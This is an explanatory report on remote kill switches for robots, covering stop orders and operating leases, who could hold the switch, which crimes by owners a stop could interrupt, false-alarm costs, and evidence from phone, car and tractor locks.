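# Remote kill switches for robots: preventing misuse by owners and limiting the power of whoever holds the switch

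## What is a remote kill switch for a robot, and who could hold it?

A remote kill switch is any means of disabling a robot from a distance, even against the wishes of the person using it. The simplest argument for having one is that an owner might use a robot to commit crimes. Suppose a man sends a humanoid robot out at night to burgle houses while he stays at home. The householder would be unwise to approach it, and the police may not learn who owns it until much later. Someone with a remote kill switch could stop the burglary by sending the robot a message that shuts it down.

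But the message will also work on other robots, because manufacturers build robots in series, with the same radio, software and way of recognising a valid command. A company or ministry that can stop the burglar's robot can therefore usually stop the one that lifts patients in a care home, and quite possibly every robot of that make in the country. A fleet-wide stop simultaneously disables all or most robots of one make, in one country or belonging to one customer.

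The holder of the switch is the person or body able to give a valid order to stop. Here, "misuse" means harmful or criminal use of a robot by its owner or user, such as using it to commit burglary. "Abuse" means that the holder uses the switch for their own ends, against the legitimate interests of owners or the public, as when a government shuts down an opposition newspaper's robots. Much of the disagreement about kill switches is about how far a society can guard against misuse without enabling abuse.

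### What separates it from other controls

Most industrial machines already have an emergency stop, a button or other local control that lets someone nearby halt the machine at once. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires one on most machinery (EUR-Lex, 2026). The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide, *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*. The control must be visible and quick to reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The machine stays stopped until someone deliberately releases the control, which allows a restart but doesn't trigger one. An emergency stop suits accidents because anyone nearby can use it without permission. It is close to useless against the burglar, because the people within reach are the victims and the owner can release the button afterwards.

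Remote driving gives a distant person far more power than a kill switch does. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "driver" may guide a machine by remote control, while the "supervisor" of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. A kill switch is narrower still, since it only needs to stop the robot. Its holder could deprive people of the robots' work, but someone who can drive the robots could also use them as a workforce or a small army.

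The update channel, the connection through which the manufacturer replaces a robot's software, is easier to overlook because nobody sells it as a kill switch. But a manufacturer that can install software without the owner's consent has a remote kill switch, because it can install a version that keeps the robot from moving. It can also install one that makes the robot do something the owner never asked for. The Machinery Regulation addresses this only by requiring records. The machine must keep a log of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload, so that a national authority can check conformity. The log helps an investigator afterwards but does not prevent the manufacturer from sending the update.

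### The five steps of a remote stop

To stop the burglar's robot, someone has to notice the misuse and someone has to decide to act. The robot's software then has to authenticate the order, and the robot has to carry it out. Later, someone has to return the robot to use.

A neighbour who films a robot being misused can see which model it is but not its serial number, and a stop order has to be sent to a specific robot. The European Parliament proposed a register of advanced robots in 2017, and China's industry ministry now wants every humanoid to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, as Global Times (2026) reported. The alternative is to let the robot's own cameras and software report suspicious behaviour, which would be quicker but would also subject honest owners to constant monitoring in their homes.

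The decision-maker must judge whether the evidence of misuse is strong enough, and whether to stop one robot or all of its owner's robots. The main risk at this step is a false stop, which disables a robot that nobody was misusing. For example, a robot carrying a television out of a house at night may be helping a burglar or helping someone move.

One body can decide to use a kill switch and another can carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, divides the work this way, though it covers large AI models and not robots as such. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security would determine that a serious incident had occurred and issue an order. The developer would then carry it out on its own servers, to which officials would have no direct access. The order would have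 to be proportionate, so a company might first have to limit access or disable one capability. Legislators could adopt a similar arrangement for robots, with a judge making the decision and the manufacturer sending the stop command. This would give the manufacturer a chance to object, but it would still be technically able to send the command without a judge's approval.

A stop order is an authenticated message that tells one or more robots to stop working. The holder usually authenticates it with a digital signature, made with a secret key. Each robot stores a matching public key, which its software can use to check the signature but not to produce one. The message also needs the robot's identifier and a date or serial number, or else an eavesdropper could record an old order and send it again. The Machinery Regulation sets the general requirement that remote-controlled machinery respond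 only to signals from the intended control units, and that a remote control affect only the machine in question. Whoever has the secret key holds the switch in practice, even if the law assigns it to someone else. Engineers can also split the power at the authentication step through threshold authorisation, which makes a stop order valid only if a set number of holders approve it, such as two of three.

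Carrying out a stop command is a physical problem, because a legged robot stays upright by constantly working its motors. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the developer documentation for the four-legged robot Spot, warns that an abrupt loss of motor power makes the robot drop. The company therefore offers two kinds of stop, described in its *E-Stop Service*. One cuts power to the motors immediately. With the other, the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power is cut. This second kind is a simple safe stop, a shutdown that first brings the robot to a state in which it endangers nobody. Sitting down is enough for a Spot that is carrying nothing, but it would not be enough for a humanoid carrying a patient down a staircase.

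Restoring the robot is the step people most easily forget, and without it every mistaken stop amounts to confiscation. A user can reset an emergency stop alone, but a remote kill switch can't allow this, because a burglar would switch his robot back on. An innocent owner therefore has to ask the switch holder to restore the robot, and that may be the same holder who stopped it by mistake. For a farmer at harvest time, how long this takes may matter more than how rarely mistakes happen.

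### Stop orders and operating leases

The switch can work in two basic ways. With a stop order, the robot runs until it receives a valid message to stop. With an operating lease, the robot stops unless it regularly renews its permission to run, so the switch holder can disable it by declining the next renewal.

A robot that waits for a stop order keeps working when its connection fails, because it cannot receive the order. This is useful when a storm takes down the mobile network, but it also lets a burglar defeat the switch by removing the antenna. A disconnected robot on a lease works only until the lease runs out, so the burglar gains nothing by cutting it off. But a long network failure, a fault in the holder's servers or the holder's bankruptcy will also stop honest owners' robots.

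The length of a lease determines how long a robot can keep running after the holder refuses to renew it, and how long an outage it can withstand. If a lease lasts 24 hours and the robot renews it every hour, an owner using the robot for burglary can continue for 23 to 24 hours after the holder refuses further renewals, but no outage shorter than 23 hours stops anybody's robot. If the lease lasts ten minutes and the robot renews it every minute, the burglar has at most ten minutes left, but any outage of ten minutes or more halts every robot it affects.

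Boston Dynamics' Spot robot already has something like both a stop order and an expiring lease. One or more outside computers must check in with the robot at set intervals. At each check-in, the robot sends a number and the computer must return it with every binary digit flipped, which shows that its program is still running. If any one computer misses its deadline, the motors lose power, as they would when a lease expires. If any one computer checks in on time but sends a stop signal, the robot stops, as it would on an order. The deadline can be a few seconds or, for the computer whose messages the robot's firmware verifies, as long as 65,530 seconds (a little over 18 hours).

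Boston Dynamics built this service to protect the customer, and it is not a kill switch in the full sense. Any program can flip the digits, so a correct reply shows that something is answering but not who. Since version 3.3 of the software, customers can also run the robot without the service. A switch meant to work against the customer would need cryptographic signatures and no way to opt out, but the timing mechanism would need little change.

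European law also requires something close to the lease. Under the Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically when it detects no validation signal within a specified time. A lost connection must also not create a hazard, including by causing the machine to drop what it is holding.

### Who could hold it

The idea of mandatory kill switches for robots reached a wide public in January 2017, when members of the European Parliament backed a draft resolution by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, and the news agency AFP reported this under the headline *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017). The resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is milder than the headline. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation, but the resolution itself was non-binding. An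 annex includes a model "licence" that advises designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives.

The annex does not identify who should control these mechanisms. "Opt-out" suggests a person standing next to the robot who wants it to stop, which is closer to an emergency stop than to a remote kill switch. A companion licence for users forbids them to use a robot in any way that contravenes legal principles or to modify one to work as a weapon. The Parliament put these restrictions and the opt-out mechanisms a few lines apart in the same document but did not connect them.

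Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, told CNN that same January that kill switches are a "no-brainer", but that it is unclear who will control them (*Killing the immortal*, 2017). He said that power could go to governments or to a system's owners. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds the same questions still open for AI systems, including who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified.

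For robots, the candidates and their motives are roughly these:

- The owner wants to stop a robot that has malfunctioned, that a thief has taken or that an employee is misusing. A hire company is an owner in this sense and has reason to distrust its customers. An owner's switch does nothing about an owner who is the burglar.
- The manufacturer wants to limit its liability and to protect its name when one of its robots turns up in a crime report. It may also find commercial uses for the power. Through the update channel it often has the switch already, so it is the holder by default wherever nobody chooses another.
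- The government of the country where the robot works wants to interrupt crimes and protect the public. Police interest in this sort of power predates humanoids: documents that came to light in 2014 showed a European police technology network proposing a device to stop cars remotely, although an EU source told CNN that nothing was then under way. A government may also want to stop robots whose owners merely oppose it.
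- A foreign government with influence over the manufacturer might want leverage, or intelligence. Two US senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, introduced a bill in 2026 to keep federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies tied to foreign adversaries. According to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*, Schumer warned of hidden access points that could enable remote control. That is a warning about what a manufacturer could build in, and not a report that anyone has found such a thing.
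- Several of these together, under threshold authorisation, would each want a way to block the others. Whether that gives better decisions or merely slower ones depends on who they are and how independent they remain.

### Why the question is practical now

In 2017 all this was close to speculation, because hardly anybody owned a robot that could carry out a burglary. But by the end of June 2026 China had made more than 40,000 humanoid robots and developed more than 400 models, and it expected to pass 100,000 units for the year. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reports these figures from an October press conference by Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry.

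A Chinese industry group also counted more than 40,000 shipments in the first half of the year, which it said was 97% of the world total. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (China Economic Net, 2026) compares this with an estimate of about 14,400 for all of 2025, but cautions that neither report disclosed how it counted. Other counts for the same half-year are lower. Counterpoint Research found just over 22,000 shipments worldwide, according to *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026), and Smart Analytics Global found about 19,100, according to *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026). The higher counts are about twice the lower ones, but both lower counts show shipments more than tripling in a year. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to reach half a million a year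 by 2030.

The market is also concentrated. China has more than 140 makers of humanoids, but two of them, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about 43% and 31% of the world's total in those six months, according to Counterpoint. Agibot alone had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If both companies can update the robots they have sold, two companies in one country could reach about three in four of the humanoids shipped in that half-year.

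Robbery using a humanoid robot is still hypothetical, and few of those machines are in a position to be used for it yet. More than 60% went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, according to Yang Liang's DoNews report on the Counterpoint figures (2026). But the update channels already exist, and manufacturers are now deciding, model by model, whose keys the robots will accept.

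## Which crimes by a robot's owner could a remote stop interrupt?

The burglar with the humanoid robot is hypothetical, but criminals have used other unmanned machines for about fifteen years. Nearly all were drones, used mainly to carry contraband and to watch people. There is much less evidence about crime with robots that walk or roll, and most of what the police say about it is a forecast.

### What criminals do now

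Prison smuggling is the most thoroughly documented criminal use of drones. The US Department of Justice recorded 130 drone incidents at federal prisons between 2015 and 2019 and thought the true number was much higher, according to Ginn and Goodwin's *Crime by Drone* (2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The Irish Prison Service detected 384 drone deliveries in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Despite battle against high-tech drone deliveries, prison contraband is on the rise* (2026). In June 2026 US prosecutors charged twelve people with conspiring to fly contraband into ten federal prisons, according to ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026). Prosecutors called it the largest arrest of its kind in US history. The group allegedly stored its goods and loaded its drones in a former daycare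 centre, according to WSB-TV's *Massive prison smuggling operation using drones, some looked like ‘small airport’* (2026).

Drone attacks are rarer, though some have been deadly. Mexican cartels began arming drones in 2017, and in 2025 Colombian traffickers used a drone to bring down a helicopter on a mission to destroy coca crops, killing all 12 officers aboard. A gang that wants to kill someone may still find it cheaper to hire a gunman, and Ginn and Goodwin expect criminals to use drones mainly for smuggling and surveillance, where drones are easy to use and cheap relative to the profit.

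In December 2025 Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a report on robots and drones. According to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, Europol dates criminal drone use to about 2010 and the first known criminal use of underwater drones to 2022, and gives examples of drone pilots selling their services online. Riehle's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (2026) explains that Europol regards 2022 as a turning point, the year organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and in the water. Drug traffickers now use them at sea to avoid port inspections, according to Belga's *Drug gangs turn to drones and submarines to bypass port controls*.

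### What Europol and others forecast

The rest of Europol's document looks ahead to 2035. In the scenarios described in Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, police have to deal with crimes by robots, including humanoids and vehicles that criminals have hijacked from other people. Europol also foresees drone swarms and wider use of drones by organised crime, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*. According to Van der Hoeven's *Europol Warns*, smuggling and reconnaissance already happen, while Europol only anticipates robots that follow or attack people.

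Hart (2025) noted in The Verge that Europol presented its scenarios as foresight, not predictions, and that robotics experts doubted robots would spread so quickly. Shipments of humanoids have since grown fast from a small base, but that growth doesn't show whether criminals will find them useful. A drone can fly over a prison wall, but it is less obvious what advantage a humanoid would give a smuggler over a van.

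Abuse within households gets less attention in the scenarios but may be the more likely problem. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) lists stalking, spying, blackmail and abuse of partners among the crimes that people can commit through connected cameras, doorbells and similar devices. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) raises a similar concern about robots, which an abuser could use, nearby or from a distance, to watch, intimidate or injure someone. Unlike a doorbell camera, a robot can follow a person from room to room and touch them.

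### Robots and the police in 2026

The clearest case so far of an owner allegedly misusing a humanoid comes from Cologne. Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a robot about four feet tall touched a 16-year-old girl indecently in the street while its owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion apparently livestreamed the scene. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* reports that officers soon found the two nearby, with the robot already in the trunk of a car, and seized the robot. Prosecutors had not filed charges at the time of the report. One of those involved said on TikTok that the robot had collided with a woman by accident, and the police did not yet know whether someone had steered it, programmed its movements beforehand, or done neither. Nigerian Tribune's *Police seize robot that touched buttocks of 16-year-old girl* quotes a police spokesman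 calling the case "new territory for us".

A remote stop would have done almost nothing for this girl, because the contact was over in moments, but it might have spared other people. Videos online also show the robot bumping into one woman and hugging others on a busy street at night, and a viewer of the livestream could have raised the alarm between encounters. If a switch may be used only against crimes, though, its holder has to know whether a robot's act counts as one. German law on sexual harassment generally requires direct physical contact between people, so the police were investigating a sexually motivated insult instead.

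In Macau that March, a 70-year-old woman looked up from her phone at night, found a humanoid robot standing right behind her and thought it was following her. Geo News' *Robot ‘arrested' in China after terrifying elderly woman* (2026) reports that, according to the police, it was waiting for the path to clear. An education centre owned the robot, and its operator said he was testing the navigation system, according to Zee News' *World's first 'robot arrest'* (2026). The woman went to hospital with palpitations and later declined to make a complaint. Two officers led the robot away, and the police gave the centre a warning. Nobody had used the robot to stalk her, and a remote stop would have left it standing motionless behind her on a narrow pavement.

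In January 2026, a burglar broke into a yoga studio in San Francisco and left in a Waymo, a driverless taxi with 29 cameras. The burglar was the taxi's customer, not its owner. By the time police obtained a warrant in April, Waymo had deleted footage and blurred faces for privacy, and police still had no suspect in June, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*, contrasts this with a case in Los Angeles in January 2025, when police found the driverless car at once and it pulled over with the suspect still inside. The outcomes differed because the Los Angeles police knew sooner which car they wanted.

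### What automation changes

An owner can use a robot to commit a crime without being there, which Europol calls "crime-at-a-distance". He is less likely to be injured, recognised by a witness or arrested at the scene, so the police lose their most direct way of ending the crime, which is to detain the person committing it. Stopping the robot partly makes up for this loss and also preserves evidence. Unmanned Airspace reports that Europol wants police to be able to stop a drone without destroying it, as they do with cars, because data on an intact machine can show what it was doing and who controlled it.

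Automation could also let one person commit more crimes at once, since a robot that needs no constant supervision leaves its owner free to run others. Today's drones are not yet that autonomous. Ginn and Goodwin asked Ukrainian drone operators how criminals might use drones, and concluded that human expertise was still central. People have to build and repair the drones, fly them, watch the drop zone and collect the goods. The alleged US prison operation involved at least twelve people.

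Those accomplices are useful to the police because they can refuse, lose their nerve, boast to a friend or testify in court. A gang leader has to worry about all of this, but an owner whose robots could do the whole job would not. A remote kill switch would again give someone outside the owner's control the power to stop the plan. It would be an imperfect replacement, though, because a lookout knows what the gang is doing, whereas a switch holder in another city knows only what somebody has reported or a sensor has picked up.

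### When there is still something to stop

A remote stop interrupts a crime only if someone notices the misuse, identifies the robot and reaches it over a working connection while there is still harm to prevent. Identification is a weak point even for drones, which regulators have had longer to write rules for. Ginn and Goodwin note that EU regulations include requirements for remote identification. Europol still lists the lack of mandatory remote identification among the gaps that hinder investigators, presumably because the requirements don't cover every drone.

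The time available varies much more from crime to crime than the other conditions do. The durations below are rough judgements.

| Misuse | Usual duration | Who might notice | What a stop could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking, or spying on a partner | Weeks or months | The victim | End it, even after days of deliberation |
| Repeated smuggling | Months, in many short trips | Guards and investigators | Prevent later trips, but rarely the first |
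| Burglary | Minutes to an hour | A neighbour or an alarm company | End it if the holder acts within minutes |
| Carrying stolen goods or a fugitive | Minutes to hours | Police who know which machine to look for | Strand the goods and preserve evidence |
| A single assault | Seconds | The victim, too late | Prevent a second assault |

A remote stop is therefore best suited to long-running crimes. A judge could spend two days considering a stalking case and the stop would still be worth ordering. But when a case can wait that long, the police can often seize the robot instead, as they did in Cologne. A remote stop is most useful when the police know which robot to stop but not where it is, or when they cannot reach it quickly. In a stalking case, it could also protect the victim while officers look for the owner.

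Smuggling falls in between, because each delivery is brief but the business goes on for months. Skai's *ΕΛ.ΑΣ.: Eπιχείρησαν να περάσουν με drones αντικείμενα στις φυλακές Δράμας και Λάρισας* (2026) describes drone deliveries to two Greek prisons on the same weekend in 2026. At Drama, a guard saw the drone approaching while prisoners were in the yard. Staff switched on a jammer, and the drone fell outside the prisoners' reach with five phones and six SIM cards. At Larissa, the drone came down in the yard and a prisoner took the parcel before staff intervened. They later found two phones in the cells. Unlike a remote kill switch, a jammer works only nearby and on whatever is in range, but the holder of a switch would also need to notice the drone while it was still in the air and be able to act without asking anyone, as the guard at Drama did.

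### An illustrative fleet

To illustrate how these conditions combine, suppose a country has 1,000,000 robots and their owners seriously misuse them 50 times a year. Both numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of misuse.

If someone notices 80% of the misuses, that leaves 40 in which a stop is possible at all. If 75% of those 40 robots are reachable, the holder can send an order to 30. If the order arrives in time for half of them, it interrupts 15 crimes. In total:

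50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 15, or 30% of the misuses.

Each condition limits how much improving the others can help. Noticing every misuse would raise the total only from 15 to about 19, while getting the order to every reachable robot in time would raise it to 30. In this fleet, faster decisions would therefore help more than better detection, but they would also leave less time to find out whether the alarm is real.

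The 50% is an average over very different crimes. It could describe a country where half the misuses are stalking and smuggling, which the holder nearly always stops in time, and the other half are sudden assaults, which the holder never stops in time. The switch would look excellent or useless depending on which crime its advocates chose as their example.

### Deterrence and displacement

A switch may also deter crimes. An owner who expects the police to stop the robot and recover it, with a record of his instructions inside, has a reason not to send it. Deterrence should be strongest for people who plan to offend repeatedly. If each misuse in the illustrative fleet has an independent 30% chance of interruption, someone who commits five has an 83% chance of being interrupted at least once. Someone planning a single attack faces only the 30% chance, and for a sudden attack the real figure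 would be far lower. The 83% is too high, however, because the chances are not really independent, and a robot that is out of the switch's reach during one crime will probably be out of reach during the next.

Some owners would turn to other methods. This happened in Irish prisons, though with a physical barrier instead of a switch. After the prison service installed metal netting at Wheatfield Prison in Dublin, drone deliveries fell by 73%, to 12 in the first four months of 2026. The Irish Times reports that gangs were going back to older smuggling methods, and that arrests had risen by 56% on the same period a year earlier, to 20. So the shift did not entirely cancel the benefit. Pushing gangs back to older methods is useful if it puts more smugglers within reach of the police, though the Irish figures do not show how much contraband still got in.

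Criminals could turn to older robots made without a kill switch, home-built machines, or robots with no connection. Professional criminals are the most likely to do this. Europol found that organised criminals can already build advanced drones themselves, and Ginn and Goodwin point out that batteries, motors and autopilots are freely on sale. Humanoids are much harder to build than drones, so a switch may be harder to avoid with humanoids for some years. The easiest owner to stop is someone who acts on impulse with an ordinary shop-bought robot, such as a man who uses his to harass a former partner.

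Suppose that, in the illustrative fleet, some criminals move to robots that the switch can't reach, and the reachable share of misused robots falls from 75% to 40%. The switch then interrupts 8 crimes a year instead of 15. Its costs hardly change, because honest owners have no reason to move.

### How many alarms would be false

To notice 80% of misuses, a country would probably need software that monitors robots for suspicious behaviour, which will sometimes flag harmless behaviour by mistake. Suppose it raises one false alarm per 100,000 robot-days, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. That would be impressively accurate, since an individual robot would cause a false alarm about once in 274 years.

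But a million robots accumulate 365 million robot-days a year, so the system would produce 3,650 false alarms, or ten a day. The misuses it detects would add 40 true alarms, so only about 1 in 92 of the 3,690 alarms would be real. The proportion is low more because misuse is rare than because the software is faulty. If the detector raised a tenth as many false alarms, about nine in ten alarms would still be false. The same would be true of the original detector in a country where misuse was ten times as common.

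If the holder stops a robot at every alarm, and each false stop costs an average of $500 in lost work and restarting the robot, the false stops cost about $1.8 million a year. That is less than $2 per robot, but about $122,000 per interrupted crime, which would be well worth spending to interrupt a killing but far too much for a burglary. The most serious false stops could also cost much more than $500. If one in a hundred left a patient without help and caused $50,000 of harm, the total cost would double.

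European police have some experience of this problem with drones. Drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, according to Euronews figures cited by Irish Examiner. But Europol warns that reports of unidentified objects can set off a large response even when later analysis suggests that people saw an ordinary aircraft or something else harmless. It advises checking a sighting against radar and other flight data before doing anything more. Robots on pavements or in kitchens have no equivalent of air traffic control, so a switch holder would have less to check an alarm against, as in Macau, where the police had to go and ask.

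A person could review each alarm before the holder stops anything. Suppose reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms and never dismiss a true one, but the delay lowers the share of robots reached in time from 50% to 40%. False stops would fall from 3,650 to 365 a year, and interrupted crimes from 15 to 12. That would be a good exchange for most crimes, but it might not be when a robot is about to attack someone. This is a reason to let the strength of the required evidence depend on how serious and imminent the harm appears.

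### Watching every home, or waiting for a report

Review also means that a stranger looks at pictures from the robot's cameras. The manufacturer could reduce the intrusion by running the detection software on the robot and sending out pictures only when there is an alarm, so that no company or ministry would receive constant video from a million homes. Reviewers would still see pictures of innocent people 3,650 times a year, and some of those people would be undressed, ill or quarrelling. Owners could not be allowed to turn the software off, because a burglar would do so, and it would therefore check innocent owners constantly for signs of crime.

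Collected recordings could also be used to commit crimes. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* links information from home devices to stalking and blackmail, among other crimes, and an archive of robot footage would hold a great deal of such information. A company can limit this danger by deleting recordings quickly and blurring faces, but doing so can deprive the police of footage they want, as happened with the San Francisco footage that Waymo deleted and blurred.

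The alternative to automatic detection is to stop a robot only when a victim, a witness or the police report a misuse. In the illustrative fleet, suppose such reports cover 25 of the 50 misuses, 75% of those robots are reachable as before, and the order arrives in time for a third of the reachable ones, because people report more slowly than software does. The switch then interrupts about 6 crimes a year. If another 100 reports a year are mistaken, one report in five is real and the false stops cost $50,000.

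Compared with this, automatic detection without review interrupts about 9 more crimes and causes 3,550 more false stops, or roughly 400 for each additional crime interrupted. Review reduces that ratio to about 46. At that rate, the main objection to automatic detection is no longer money but the monitoring that a million households would have to accept so that the holder could interrupt about six more crimes a year.

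Even those six may be too many. Victims of stalking often have weeks to report it, and investigators of smuggling have months, so reports work best for the crimes that a stop suits best. Neither reports nor automatic detection helps much against an assault that lasts seconds. Automatic detection has an advantage over reports mainly in crimes that last minutes or hours with no witness, such as the burglary of an empty house, but a householder's own detector could catch those too. Prisons already do this by watching their own yards for drones, which requires nothing of drone owners elsewhere.

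A person whose partner uses a robot to spy on her may not know about it, or may be afraid to report it while they share a home. An abuser could also make a false report, claiming that his disabled partner's robot is dangerous in order to deprive her of its help. The holder of the switch would have to check who is reporting and what evidence they have before stopping a robot that someone depends on, and this would take up some of the time in which a stop could still be useful.

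## Have remote switches reduced theft and misuse where they exist?

The best evidence on remote disabling comes from phones, because millions of people carry one with a remote lock and police record phone thefts. The evidence on vehicles consists mostly of individual cases. Remote disabling of exported weapons has been proposed but not tried, and for robots there is one well-known dispute. The phone and vehicle switches mostly protect owners from thieves, which is easier than stopping owners from misusing a device.

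### Phones

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. An owner whose iPhone goes missing can lock it from another device, and a thief who wipes the phone still can't set it up without the owner's password. This makes stolen iPhones hard to resell, so thieves have less reason to steal them, although the lock can't stop someone from taking a phone.

Minnesota and California both passed laws on phone locks in 2014, and California's is much stricter. The California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017) requires a smartphone made since July 2015 to prompt its owner during setup to turn on a lock that survives a factory reset. The owner can undo the lock after recovering the phone and can opt out at any time. The law doesn't require the lock to block emergency calls. Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325F.698* (2025) requires only that a phone come with free antitheft software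 or be able to download it. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) relayed a complaint from The Verge that Minnesota's law was toothless because it didn't require a kill switch.

California's legislators wanted more than an optional phone lock. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis, SB 962* (2014) compares widespread locking to vaccination, where 80% to 95% of people may need the vaccine before a disease stops spreading. If nearly every phone has a lock, a thief has to assume that any phone he steals will be worthless, which gives some protection even to people who never turned on the lock.

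Thefts fell after Apple introduced its lock. Between January 2013 and December 2014, iPhone thefts dropped by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch*. Thefts of all smartphones fell by less, 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York. In London the monthly average halved. The figures come from the office of Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, who was campaigning for kill switches. They predate July 2015, when both state laws began to apply to new phones, so they are evidence about Apple's lock but provide little evidence about the effect of legislation.

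Some of the fall in phone thefts may reflect a general decline in theft. In San Francisco, all robberies and thefts fell by 22% over the same period, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. If iPhone thefts had only followed that trend, there would have been 78 in 2014 for every 100 in 2013. There were 60, or about 23% fewer. By the same calculation, thefts of all smartphones were only about 6% below the trend. Both estimates are probably too low, because phones were a large part of what San Francisco's robbers took, so the fall in phone thefts helped lower the overall figure.

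Policing may also explain some of the fall in phone thefts. San Francisco's transit agency reported 77% fewer smartphone thefts after a $1 million federal grant paid for more police patrols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection. That drop is larger than any credited to a lock, though it covers only one transit system. But patrols protect every phone on a bus, so they don't explain why iPhone thefts fell so much faster than thefts of other phones.

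Thieves may have switched to other brands. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported early figures in which thefts of Samsung products rose as robberies of Apple products fell, and Schneiderman concluded that criminals had learned to target devices without a kill switch. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, disputed that Samsung had become the thieves' favourite. A steep percentage rise can start from a small number, and thefts of a brand also rise when more people own it. Some displacement seems likely given how the lock works, but it didn't cancel the benefit, because total smartphone thefts fell in both cities.

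The national figures are less precise. Consumer Reports' *3.1 Million Smart Phones Were Stolen in 2013* (2014) estimated that US thefts nearly doubled, from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013. Its *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimated 2.1 million for 2014, about a third fewer than the year before. However, the two surveys used slightly different methods, and thefts in 2014 were still above the 2012 estimate.

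The Behavioural Insights Team, a British policy research organisation, worked with the Home Office to study Metropolitan Police records of phone thefts from August 2012 to January 2014. They compared each model's risk of theft with the average across all handsets, so a general fall in crime would not by itself make one model look safer. They concluded that manufacturers' security functions had reduced thefts. But their data covered only about four months after Apple's Activation Lock appeared, too short a time to see how thieves would adapt.

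Thieves seem to have adapted to phone locks. BBC News reported in October 2025 that phone thefts in London had risen from about 28,600 in 2020 to about 80,600 in 2024. The pandemic kept people at home in 2020, which exaggerates the rise, but locks were standard on new phones throughout the period. Police had just broken up a gang that they suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Thieves can still sell a locked phone's screen and other parts, and they may trick the owner into giving up the password. Phone locks probably reduced theft in their first years, but they have not kept it low everywhere.

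The digital rights group EFF opposed the California bill because it didn't make clear who could activate the switch, and because police or attackers might exploit it. In 2011 BART, a rail operator in the San Francisco area, had cut off mobile service during protests. California responded with a law restricting such interruptions, and the phone law applies those restrictions to government requests. EFF argued that a legal restriction protects people less than having phones that no one can shut off remotely. The opt-out offers limited protection because few people change a default setting.

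### Cars and tractors

Since its 2009 models, General Motors has offered a way to slow stolen cars remotely through its OnStar subscription service. The owner reports the theft to the police, and OnStar locates the car by satellite. Once an officer has the car in sight and confirms that conditions are safe, an OnStar operator sends a signal that reduces engine power. The driver can still steer and brake as the car slows. In October 2009, the system ended a police chase in Visalia, California, after an armed man took a Chevrolet Tahoe from its driver.

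OnStar's remote safe stop includes a human check at the scene, and it works even when the thief plans to use the car instead of selling it. But a successful chase doesn't show how many thefts or injuries the system prevents overall. The system also depends on an owner who wants the police to find the car, and someone using his own car to flee a crime would not call OnStar.

The best-known case involving farm machinery comes from the war in Ukraine. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Some of them travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. According to CNN's unnamed source, the thieves then found they couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

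CNN did not establish whether the dealer or Deere sent the command, or whether the machines stayed locked. Its source said that the thieves appeared to have found people in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that the machines would be worth something even as spare parts. The lock evidently didn't deter the theft. It may have kept the thieves from harvesting with the machines, which is still useful, but the evidence is one source's account of one theft. The case also alarmed some farmers, because manufacturers can use software locks against owners who repair their own machines.

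### Weapons

In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including M1 Abrams tanks. The United States was soon bombing weapons it had supplied. In response, Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, argued in the Scientific American essay *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that if an iPhone deserves a kill switch, one is worth considering for a tank.

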